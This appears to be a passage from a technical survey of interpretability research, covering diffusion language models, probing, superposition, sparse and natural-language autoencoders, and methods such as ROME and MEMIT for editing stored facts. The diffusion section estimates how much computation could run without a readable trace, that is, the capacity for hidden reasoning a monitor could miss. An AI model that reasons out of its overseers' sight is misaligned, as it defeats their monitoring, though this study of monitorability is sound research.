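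The factor was 17.8 with the older scoring method, which averages over random orders of filling in the text. Diffusion models do not use random orders in practice, and scoring the same models in the order they would actually use reduced the factor to 12.8. Generating text in blocks, with separate parts of the network for finished and unfinished text, reduced it further, to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 for eight and 3.0 for four. A block of one token would be ordinary autoregressive generation, so part of the reduction comes from making diffusion models more like autoregressive ones. This is the best-matched comparison of training, but it measures prediction rather than control.

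The gap is smaller in finished products. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, scored 91.7 percent on AIME and 79.4 percent on LiveCodeBench in Google DeepMind's tests, slightly above Gemma 4. It scored below Gemma 4 on GPQA Diamond (75.2 percent) and IFEval (97.0 percent). Its size is not public. The best diffusion models in these tests perform about as well as a medium-sized open autoregressive model. Their main advantage is speed. DiffusionGemma produces about 1,480 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 303 for an optimised version of Gemma 4. However, Gemma 4 becomes more efficient once a chip serves more than about 32 users at once.

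### Inside a diffusion model

Diffusion language models do a great deal of computation between one readable text and the next, which raises a new question for interpretability. Each pass of DiffusionGemma receives the current draft and a set of vectors that encode the model's previous predictions. If people cannot interpret those vectors, the model could reason across many passes without leaving a readable trace.

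*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates the longest chain of computation that could run without passing through anything readable. The upper bound is 23,571 sequential operations if the states between passes are readable, and 608,016 if they are not. These figures limit how much hidden reasoning is possible but do not show that any takes place. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* treats the states as readable, citing evidence that the vectors translate reliably into tokens.

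Masked diffusion may also make some experiments easier. Researchers can measure how much a word matters by replacing it with a mask, a neutral substitute that these models have seen throughout training. They can also fix a later word and observe how the model fills in the earlier ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives similar reasons for basing its model, Steerling, on masked diffusion. Steerling also has an added module that represents concepts explicitly. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders, which researchers first developed on autoregressive transformers, to diffusion language models.

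## How knowledge is represented inside the model

Probes are the simplest way to find out what information a model's activations hold. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the check against random labels into a measure. Their control task gives words random labels, which a probe can only memorize. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

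Suppose one probe predicts parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy and random labels with 70 percent, while a more flexible probe scores 98 and 95 percent. The first probe's selectivity, the difference between its two accuracies, is 27 points and the second's is 3, so the first is better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy on parts of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes tend to be selective and nonlinear ones less so.

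This control is imperfect because accuracy on random labels depends partly on the network, so low selectivity is not always due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes learned random labels much better from a trained network than from an untrained one. Researchers often probe an untrained network as a second control.

### A board inside a game model

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model never received the rules or a picture of the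 board.

After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, because a version trained on games beginning with just three of the four possible opening moves made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

Nonlinear probes could read the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent at the best layer, compared with at least 25 percent for an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked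 just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the model was not simply recalling similar games.

Linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20 percent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that these probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Let m be +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc's colour is then m × t, which no weighted sum of m and t can reproduce. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent accuracy.

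A linear representation also makes editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at every layer. The edited model made an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they removed a disc, compared with about 2.7 without the edit.

An edit can change a model's output as intended without revealing how the model normally produces that output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some property, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. A researcher who picks the diagonal direction (1, 1) and copies the component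 along it from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) gets (0, −1). This changes the output through the second coordinate, which the model never uses in normal operation. In Othello, such an accident is unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves on a thousand different boards.

The board representation does not explain everything the model does. In the second half of a game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler method may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the model's predictions at that stage, so the model probably combines several methods. Yuan and Søgaard later found board representations in seven language models trained on Othello, including T5 and Llama 2 (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

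### Maps of places and dates

In ordinary text, the coordinates of places and the dates of events are a rough equivalent of the Othello board. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models tens of thousands of names, such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra". They trained probes to predict the location or date from the activation at the last token of each name. The table gives the share of the variation (R²) that the probes explained for names they were not trained on, using activations from the 70-billion-parameter model.

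| Names | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Nonlinear probes had little advantage over linear ones, so most of the information they could read was also available to a linear probe. Probes performed better on larger models. Putting ten random tokens before a name made the probes perform worse.

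The probe could achieve these scores even if the model had no map and represented only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn the countries' coordinates from its own training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld one country at a time from that data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. The share rose from 7 percent in the ordinary test to 16 percent for withheld countries, still below the 50 percent that random predictions would give. The probe usually put a withheld country in the right direction but not in exactly the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence for a map, because features for larger regions could produce a similar result. They also found individual neurons that track place or time, and used basic interventions to check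 that the model uses them.

### Directions in activation space

These results support the linear representation hypothesis, which has two parts. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength:

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Suppose "royal" is the direction (1, 0) and "female" is (0, 1). Leaving aside everything else about the words, "man" is then (0, 0), "woman" (0, 1), "king" (1, 0) and "queen" (1, 1). This gives

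king − man + woman = (1, 0) − (0, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) = queen

Word embeddings from before the transformer era roughly follow this pattern of representing features as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) argues that this representation suits how networks compute. Most of a network's computation consists of multiplying vectors by matrices, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

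Some features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle. With Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday would be at about (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Neither coordinate means anything on its own, and the two are not independent, because the angle determines both. The circle contradicts the idea that every feature has a single direction, but because it lies in a plane, it is compatible with the idea that activations are sums of features.

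Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 such sentences correctly, and 125 of 144 similar sentences about months. The researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a sentence about the other day.

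They also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time to a day moved it by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. Moving the activation around the circle in an early layer changed the model's behaviour in seven steps. The model therefore seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle, and points between them mean little.

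*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is a separate linear direction, is almost certainly false for transformer language models. Many features are still close enough to linear for probes and similar tools to be useful.

### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. But if the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, there is room for far more. A standard calculation with random vectors guarantees at least

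N = exp(dε²/4)

directions such that no two have a cosine above ε in absolute value. Xiaomi's smaller model has d = 4,096. With ε = 0.1, this gives about 28,000 directions, and with ε = 0.2 about 6 × 10¹⁷. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions.

Superposition causes interference, because each active feature also produces a small reading along the directions of the others. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If 100 features of strength 1 are active, their combined effect on the reading of another feature is about √100/64, or 0.16, which a network can filter out. If 4,096 are active, the interference is as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

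Elhage and colleagues tested a small network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, in directions that form a regular pentagon. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the correct feature. But if two non-neighbouring features are active at that strength, each has a reading of only 0.19 and the inactive feature between them has 0.62, so the same filtering leaves only the inactive feature.

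This would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far their results extend to real networks. Nearly perpendicular directions are useful only if later layers can read them reliably. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons even if each feature must be readable by a linear method.

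### Sparse autoencoders

If features are in superposition, researchers cannot find them by examining neurons one at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them from a large sample of activations, without labels. For an activation h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one entry in the dictionary, a direction that should correspond to a feature, and z gives the strength of each entry. Training minimizes

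‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalizes differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second favours explanations with few active entries, and λ sets how strongly. The second term also makes the strengths too small. If h is exactly twice a dictionary entry of length 1 and λ is 0.4, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.8, not 2. Newer versions avoid this by limiting the active entries in other ways, such as keeping only a fixed number of the strongest.

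Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, and allowed between 80 and 320 active entries per token. Early dictionaries from small transformers contained entries for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and other groups have since built dictionaries for large models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Entries can also be abstract. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 read an arithmetic problem with the answer 491, an entry for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model had written anything.

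Researchers have also used dictionaries to find structures they had not specified in advance. Engels and colleagues found circles for days, months and years by grouping similar entries from GPT-2's dictionary. Few of the other groups, about 1,000 in all, had a recognizable meaning, and the researchers do not know why.

### Problems with dictionaries

The reconstruction ĥ always leaves out part of the activation. If researchers replace h with an edited reconstruction, the model's behaviour may change because of the missing part instead of the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation:

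h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

where z′ contains the edited strengths. This preserves the part that the dictionary missed.

A concept may also be spread over several entries, or a specialized entry may take over some of a general entry's cases. For example, a dictionary might have an entry for cities that is inactive for "Boston" because a separate Boston entry already encodes that Boston is a city. Information may therefore be present even when the entry for it is inactive. The entries also depend on the training run's settings and random starting values.

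The labels are another weak point. A person or a language model usually names an entry after reading the texts that activate it most, which Lamsiyah and colleagues count as weak evidence. A better test is whether the label predicts how the entry responds to new texts, including similar texts chosen to mislead. If an entry labelled "flight bookings" also responds to hotel bookings, the label is too narrow. Some automatic scores are too lenient to reveal a problem, because they are about as high for a language model with random weights as for a trained one.

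Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were much rarer than others. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders mainly recovered the most common features. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary of features is mostly wrong.

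One study on Gemma 2 2B compared ordinary dictionaries with restricted ones, which had to keep some of their random starting values or stay close to them. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Because the scores are so close, they cannot establish that training found the model's own features. Training may still have found some, since not all the restricted dictionaries were truly random. In one version, each entry had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a perpendicular direction and so leaves considerable room to move towards a real feature.

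How useful a dictionary is depends on the task. If researchers can already define a property, they can train a probe directly on the activations to detect it. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the apparent advantage of dictionaries in classification shrank considerably once the comparison included better probes. The main argument for keeping dictionaries is that they can help researchers find properties nobody thought to look for, which probes cannot do.

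### Descriptions in plain language

Some newer methods produce sentences instead of dictionary entries. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, using examples with known answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies the blind spots such an oracle can have for particular concepts.

The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic does not need known answers. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes a description z. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Together they minimize

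‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the second copy's reconstruction. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. Both copies first practise on summaries of ordinary text, since the first would otherwise write nonsense. The finished systems explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and so before the model had written any Russian. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

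The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general topic were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning that way.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a more basic objection to rewarding reconstruction, which is that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Earlier results by Chalnev, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), support this. Descriptions from a similar system were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 percent of cases,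 but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found signs of this problem during training. Using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they measured how often descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem. The frequency rose during the first 100 rounds of training but later fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. They note that a description could score well by repeating the text. Rewarding true claims near the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead had the second model predict a range of possible activations, which slowed the growth of false claims.

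Better descriptions of a model's activations may still not reveal why it made a particular choice. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B misleading hints and tested whether the descriptions revealed which wrong answers the hints had caused. None of their changes to the method made the descriptions better at this, perhaps because the activations contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint.

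### Structure beyond the next word

Othello-GPT learned the state of the board and Llama 2 learned the latitude of places because this information helps to predict tokens, although neither model was scored on it during training. The legal moves in Othello depend on the board, and the text after a place name may mention the place's climate, its language or a neighbouring city.

The statistics of text explain some of the shapes found in models' representations. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that this regularity makes simple word-embedding models arrange the months in a circle, and find the predicted shapes in large language models too. The pattern remains even if they remove every sentence that mentions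 two months, because other words also vary with the season. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* to explain why language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere.

A transformer can learn a shape from such statistics without learning a complete model of the world. In the experiments by Teoh and colleagues, a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan predicted legal turns but had learned a faulty map. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes testing models more strictly by adapting them to many small datasets and examining how they extrapolate. For instance, a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits should extrapolate according to Newton's laws.

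Models can also infer more from a text than they can report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They gave it either the text or natural-language descriptions of its activations while it processed the text. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. Post-training had probably never taught it to answer such questions, but an author's age, period and native language all affect which words come next.

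## Locating and editing single facts

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model will usually continue with "Paris". It must store this fact somewhere in its weights and retrieve it when it processes the prompt. Researchers who understood both storage and retrieval should be able to edit the fact, for instance so that the model answers "Rome", without changing anything else. Editing a fact therefore directly tests whether understanding how a model works internally gives control over its output.

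### Feed-forward layers as memories

MLPs contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argue that each one works as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + …

where x is the activation at one position and f sets negative numbers to zero. Each key kᵢ determines which inputs switch a memory on, and the value vᵢ is the vector that the memory then adds to the residual stream. (Attention has its own, separate keys and values.) If a key matched mentions of the Eiffel Tower, its value could make "Paris" more probable.

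Geva and colleagues examined 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 memories per layer. A graduate student read the 25 text fragments that most activated each key and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Most patterns in the lower layers were superficial, such as fragments ending in "substitutes", while more of those in the upper layers concerned meaning, such as fragments about television shows.

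The values were harder to interpret. When the researchers converted each value into a ranking of tokens, in at most 3.5 percent of cases (compared with 0.0004 percent by chance) the top token matched the word following the text fragment that most strongly activated the key. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's memories, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual memory. A fact about the Eiffel Tower is therefore more likely to depend on many memories together than on a single one. Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that people can interpret these memories almost as well as the entries of a separately trained dictionary.

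### Three steps of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed facts from storage to output in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Applied to the Eiffel Tower, their account has three steps:

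1. At the last token of the subject, "Tower", the early MLPs add many things associated with it, such as Paris, France and iron.
2. Information about the relation, "is in the city of", reaches the last position.
3. In later layers, attention at the last position uses the relation to extract "Paris" from the information at "Tower".

The researchers traced this flow by blocking attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45 percent in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

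They then converted the activation at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. In later layers, nearly half of the top 50 were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs reduced this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

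For 68.2 percent of the prompts given to GPT-2, the final answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position. That token ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's activation, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. In 30 percent of these cases for GPT-2 and 39 percent for GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head linked the subject to the answer, so attention stores some of the facts too.

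Models also differ in how much they rely on MLPs and attention to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find the activations that carry a fact. The method processes the same prompt three times:

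1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the software records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the software replaces one activation with its clean version.

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run. Restoring the activation then recovers 0.4 of the 0.8 that the noise removed.

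Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

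### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by rewriting facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes one matrix W, the second of the two in a middle-layer MLP. ROME treats W as a store that turns key vectors into value vectors. A key here is the whole vector that enters W. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method takes three steps:

1. Record the vector that enters W at "Tower", averaged over several random openings placed before the name. This is the key k\*.
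2. Use gradient descent to find an output v\* that would make the model answer "Rome". A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the desired output and the current one, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text. The edited matrix fits the existing associations with the smallest squared error of any matrix that turns k\* into exactly v\*. The change to W is one column multiplied by one row, which is called a rank-one matrix.

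A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let the output (1, 0) mean Paris and (0, 1) mean Rome. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0), the Louvre has the key (1, 1), and W sends both to Paris. With a semicolon between rows,

W = [1 0; 0 0], C = [2 1; 1 1], C⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

so C⁻¹k\* = (1, −1), and the denominator of Λ is 1. The gap is Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), which gives

Ŵ = [1 0; 0 0] + [−1 1; 1 −1] = [0 1; 1 −1]

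The new matrix maps the Eiffel Tower's key to (0, 1) (Rome) and still maps the Louvre's key to (1, 0) (Paris). Without C, the edit would have mapped the Louvre's key to Rome too, because the two keys overlap. C protects only the keys used to compute it, so a third landmark with the key (2, 1) would go from (2, 0) to (1, 1), an equal mixture of Paris and Rome. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so no edit can protect all of them exactly.

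On GPT-J, ROME made a false new answer more probable than the true one in 99.9 percent of 2,000 cases, and in 99.1 percent when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable in 78.9 percent of cases after the edit, compared with 83.0 percent before. Fine-tuning one layer inserted the new fact just as well, but the true answer for similar subjects was then more probable in only 10.3 percent of cases.

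The edits also affected longer text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician", but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy. Each edit works in only one direction, however, as the reversal curse would suggest. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not include the tower when it lists Roman landmarks.

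This way of storing facts doesn't seem to depend on attention or left-to-right generation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, which is not a transformer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that masked diffusion models also recall facts through early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the editing methods still assume the answer comes after the subject. A diffusion model may have to fill in an answer that comes before the subject.

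### Thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its edits interfere with each other. After 10,000 of them, GPT-J's combined score for new facts, rephrasings and similar subjects was 50.3 out of 100. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts a whole batch together. The change to one layer is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

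The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the gaps between the desired and current outputs. C₀ is a multiple of ROME's C, and a larger multiple protects old associations more strongly. Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not force every new fact to fit exactly.

MEMIT spreads the change over layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. The first of these layers closes a sixth of the gap, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. With 10,000 edits, MEMIT's combined score was 85.8. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9 percent of cases, and in 88.6 percent when the prompt was rephrased.

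### Where tracing points and where edits work

ROME and MEMIT edit the layers that causal tracing picks out on average. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layer where it locates that particular fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits in the usual layers still worked.

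At ROME's default layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

Part of the explanation is that ROME rarely failed. Its average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained much less of the variance in success, 58.5 percent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

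They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because the residual stream is a sum, so a large enough addition towards "Rome" can outweigh several smaller ones towards "Paris". Tracing measures where information about the fact is during normal operation, while editing depends on where a new signal can override the existing ones. Tracing did help in choosing the token, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at others.

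### Facts that follow from the edit

If a model is edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should also say that the tower is in Italy and that a visitor from Paris would have to leave the city to see it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models draw such conclusions. They counted only successful edits and related facts that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so failures on this test do not come from failed edits or missing knowledge.

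Weight-editing methods averaged 38 to 66 percent across the six kinds of test. They did well when a question used another name for the same subject, but ROME did much worse on GPT-2 when a question required a logical consequence of the edit (26.5 percent) or combined the new fact with another one (about 38 percent). Larger models did better.

In samples of 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME, the model gave the old answer, such as that the tower is in France, in only 20.5 to 27 percent of cases. In the others, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or wrote something like "unknown". The edit had therefore often disturbed related knowledge without updating it.

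The three-step account of recall offers a likely reason. If the early MLPs add "Paris" and "France" at "Tower" separately, replacing one does not replace the other. ROME also optimizes v\* only for the question about the city, not for facts that follow from the answer.

### Letting the edited model write

Most tests of editing gave the model the correct answer's earlier tokens as it predicted each next one (teacher forcing) and ignored any output beyond the correct answer's length. A user cannot supply those tokens or that length. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions from ordinary question-answering datasets that the models had got wrong. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96 percent, but under realistic testing the average on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5 percent.

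They then changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. The table gives ROME's success rate in percent for questions with and without task instructions in front.

| How the test works | Bare question | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model receives the correct earlier tokens | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| Model builds on its own tokens | 96.7 | 85.1 |
| Another model judges the answer as a whole | 95.4 | 78.3 |
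| Model also decides when to stop | 47.8 | 55.6 |

Removing the correct tokens lowers the scores, but the largest drop comes when the model has to end the answer itself. One edited model correctly wrote that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the right name over and over, a milder fault than a false statement. After these edits, the models gave the right answer first but could not use it in a sentence.

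### Repeated edits

Facts change continually, so a company would have to keep editing the same model. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, and models edited with ROME or MEMIT then answered at most 0.2 percent of questions about the edited facts correctly. The best method, a form of fine-tuning called FT-M, averaged 40.5 percent. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a slow loss of earlier edits and other facts, followed by a sudden collapse. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse on Llama-2-13B, where ROME's success rate fell from 57.4 percent for single edits to 0.5 percent for a long series.

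Newer methods try to keep each edit from changing existing knowledge. In the two-dimensional example, the edit did not affect the Louvre because the row added to W, (1, −1), was at right angles to the Louvre's key. AlphaEdit requires this for all the keys whose outputs should be preserved. However, it can only estimate those keys from a sample, so each edit still changes existing knowledge slightly, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that these changes accumulate over a series of edits.

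Other recent work has made long series of edits far more stable. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the success of several methods to a shared normalization step, without which performance collapses immediately. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose different layers for different facts, and in its examples both early and recent edits still work after 20,000 edits. Choosing which layers to edit for each fact may therefore be useful, even though causal tracing is a poor guide to that choice.

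*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) gives a procedure whose result after every edit is identical to inserting all the facts so far in one batch. It finds that batch editing remains effective at 10,000 edits. The procedure solves the problem of accumulation across sequential edits, but its results can be only as good as those of batch editing. In Yang and colleagues' realistic tests, no method, including MEMIT, scored above 30 percent on 1,000 edits inserted in batches.

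### Putting the fact in the prompt

A user can also put the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues did this by writing "Imagine that" before the new fact. On related facts, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points with LLaMA. When the method failed with LLaMA, the model usually declined to answer instead of inventing something. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that, in models that handle images, facts in the prompt carry over better to related questions, and attributes this to the models' ability to reason about text in their context.

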